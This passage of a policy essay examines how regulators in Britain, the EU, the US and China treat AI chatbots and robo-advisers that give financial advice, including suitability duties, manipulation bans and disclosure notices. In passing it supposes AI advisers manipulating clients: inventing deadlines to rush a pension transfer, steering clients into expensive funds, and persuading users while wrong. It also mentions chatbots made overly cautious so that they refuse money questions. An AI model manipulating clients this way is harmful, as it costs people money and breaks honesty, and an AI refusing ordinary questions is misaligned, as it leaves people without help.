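An authorised robo-adviser that gives personal recommendations on pensions must find out about a client's pension withdrawals before it recommends anything, then explain why the recommendation suits her. If the advice was unsuitable, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to compensate her. Many robo-advisers avoid these duties by not advising on existing pensions, so she may get no advice from a regulated service.

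A general chatbot will usually answer straight away. A good one may ask when she needs the money and give better advice than the robo-adviser would have. But as long as the chatbot stays outside financial regulation, its provider has no suitability duty to make sure that it asks, and she could have a right to complain about the robo-adviser's advice but not about the same advice from the chatbot. *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 report for the FCA, found that around 26% of British adults trust general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few people realise the formal routes to redress won't apply (Mills, 2026).

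ESMA describes a similar gap in the EU. Its *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (2025) warns that public AI tools can give "highly convincing and apparently professional advice" without any obligation to act in the user's best interest. It also tells people not to share their age or financial situation with such tools. This is sensible for privacy, but a chatbot that doesn't know a user is 61 and about to start withdrawals can't judge how much risk she should take.

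The gap exists partly because British law regulates recommendations about particular investments much more strictly than remarks about types of investment. "Shares tend to grow faster than bonds over long periods" is general information. "Move £150,000 into this global share fund" looks far more like a personal recommendation, especially from a chatbot that has just read the customer's account balances. The FCA's published position is that users of general-purpose AI aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, while acknowledging real legal complications.

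American law is similarly open to interpretation. The Advisers Act applies to people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The provider of a chatbot that charges a monthly subscription and comments on a user's own holdings might meet that definition. The provider can state that it doesn't offer investment advice, but regulators consider what a business does as well as how it describes itself.

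Mills proposed that the FCA review the impact of general chatbots within three to six months, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). He didn't recommend bringing them under financial regulation immediately. The review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* explains that the FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to extend regulation or leave things as they are.

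EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that in October the FCA urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clear, and said it was folding six of Mills's recommendations into existing work. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out advocating new legislation. For now, the FCA is asking providers of general chatbots to give clearer notices and authorised firms to deliver good outcomes.

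Software that acts for users may bring its maker under regulation sooner than software that only advises them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out the regulator's expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Technology companies could come within financial regulation as their products start to arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A company might therefore need authorisation for software that moves a customer's pension, but not for software that persuades the customer to move it, which is the kind most experiments on overtrust examine.

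TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes unequal competition between regulated firms, which have duties about advice and promotions, and AI platforms, which exert similar influence without those duties. A bank could respond by making its chatbot so cautious that clients ask ChatGPT about their pensions instead.

### Bans on manipulation

The EU's ban on manipulation comes closest to regulating persuasion itself. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It has been in force since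 2 February 2025, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Further bans were added to Article 5 on 2 December 2026, but the manipulation ban remains in place.

A firm can break the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI without intending to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* gives a financial example from the European Commission's guidelines, AI-enabled dark patterns (deceptive interface designs) that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments. A chatbot that invents a deadline to hurry a client into a pension transfer could well qualify.

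The ban on manipulative techniques is much harder to apply to ordinary friendliness. The friendly chat in Hildebrand and Bergner's Study 4 would cost a client with $40,000 only about $44 a year in extra fees, which few courts would call significant harm. A bank with a million such clients would collect about $44 million a year. Because the ban covers harm to groups as well as individuals, a regulator could argue that the total is what matters, but it would still have to show that thanking clients and sending them smiley faces was a manipulative technique.

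It would also need evidence that the adviser's humanlike manner changed what clients did. No single conversation can provide this, because nobody knows what the client would have done with a plainer adviser. Firms that test two versions of a chatbot against each other may have this evidence in their files.

In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to stop advisers and brokers from using predictive technology, including AI, to influence investors for the firm's benefit and to the investor's detriment, as Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains. Firms would have had to eliminate such conflicts of interest or neutralise their effects, and disclosure alone would not have been enough. A friendly AI adviser that steered clients into expensive funds would have been an obvious target of the rule.

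On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew its proposed rule on predictive data analytics and said it doesn't intend to finalise it (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). Registered advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty. General law against deception also covers companies that aren't advisers. The Federal Trade Commission used that law against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The case concerned a false claim about competence, which is easier to prove than the effect of a warm tone.

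China has gone further in regulating humanlike behavior itself. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). Providers must assess a service's safety and report to provincial authorities before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

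IAPP's *China's new AI rules* explains that the Chinese rules respond mainly to emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older adults. They may therefore not cover a polite portfolio chatbot, but one that remembers a client's divorce and consoles her about it is closer to what the regulators had in mind. Attachment and overtrust are also different problems, so a rule that prevents attachment might do little to reduce reliance on bad advice.

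### Why regulators and firms rely on notices

Regulators have good practical reasons to favor notices. A single rule can cover both chatbots that sell shoes and chatbots that discuss pensions, and an inspector can quickly see whether a firm has complied. Checking whether advice is suitable requires a knowledgeable reviewer and full information about the client's circumstances. Notices also leave the decision to the user, which matters to people who think adults should be free to choose where they get advice.

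Heavier duties could also leave people without help. Mills reports that only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion is held in low-interest accounts. If every general-purpose chatbot had to meet the standards of an authorised adviser, some providers would probably block questions about money. For someone who has never had an adviser, a decent answer without legal protection may be better than a refusal.

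Firms also cite the cost of detailed rules. The Insured Retirement Institute, an American industry body, objected that the SEC's 2023 proposal would impose "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens" and could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Firms have self-interested reasons to prefer disclaimers too, since these cost almost nothing, support the argument that a chatbot isn't giving regulated advice, and make the user responsible for checking its output.

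There are reasons to require firms to disclose that an adviser is an AI, but disclosure doesn't solve overtrust. A notice corrects the belief that the adviser is human, which most people in the experiments didn't hold. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment knew it was an AI, and it still often persuaded them when it was wrong. Tests of AI notices have found little effect on users' opinions. The Commission's hope that Article 50 will reduce overreliance therefore has weak support, except where people mistake the AI for a human, as they might on the phone with a natural-sounding voice.

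A notice might make clients more open about their debts, and it might lead those who think computers are better than humans with numbers to trust Sophie's figures more rather than less.

Regulators can use the Consumer Duty to look at behaviour. The FCA could ask a bank to test its chatbot against a plainer version, using practice money and a mix of suitable and unsuitable portfolios, and to report the results. The test would need about 1,200 people, a small number for a bank with millions of customers. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same test on their finance features, but the FCA can't use the Consumer Duty to require this while their chatbots remain outside its rules.
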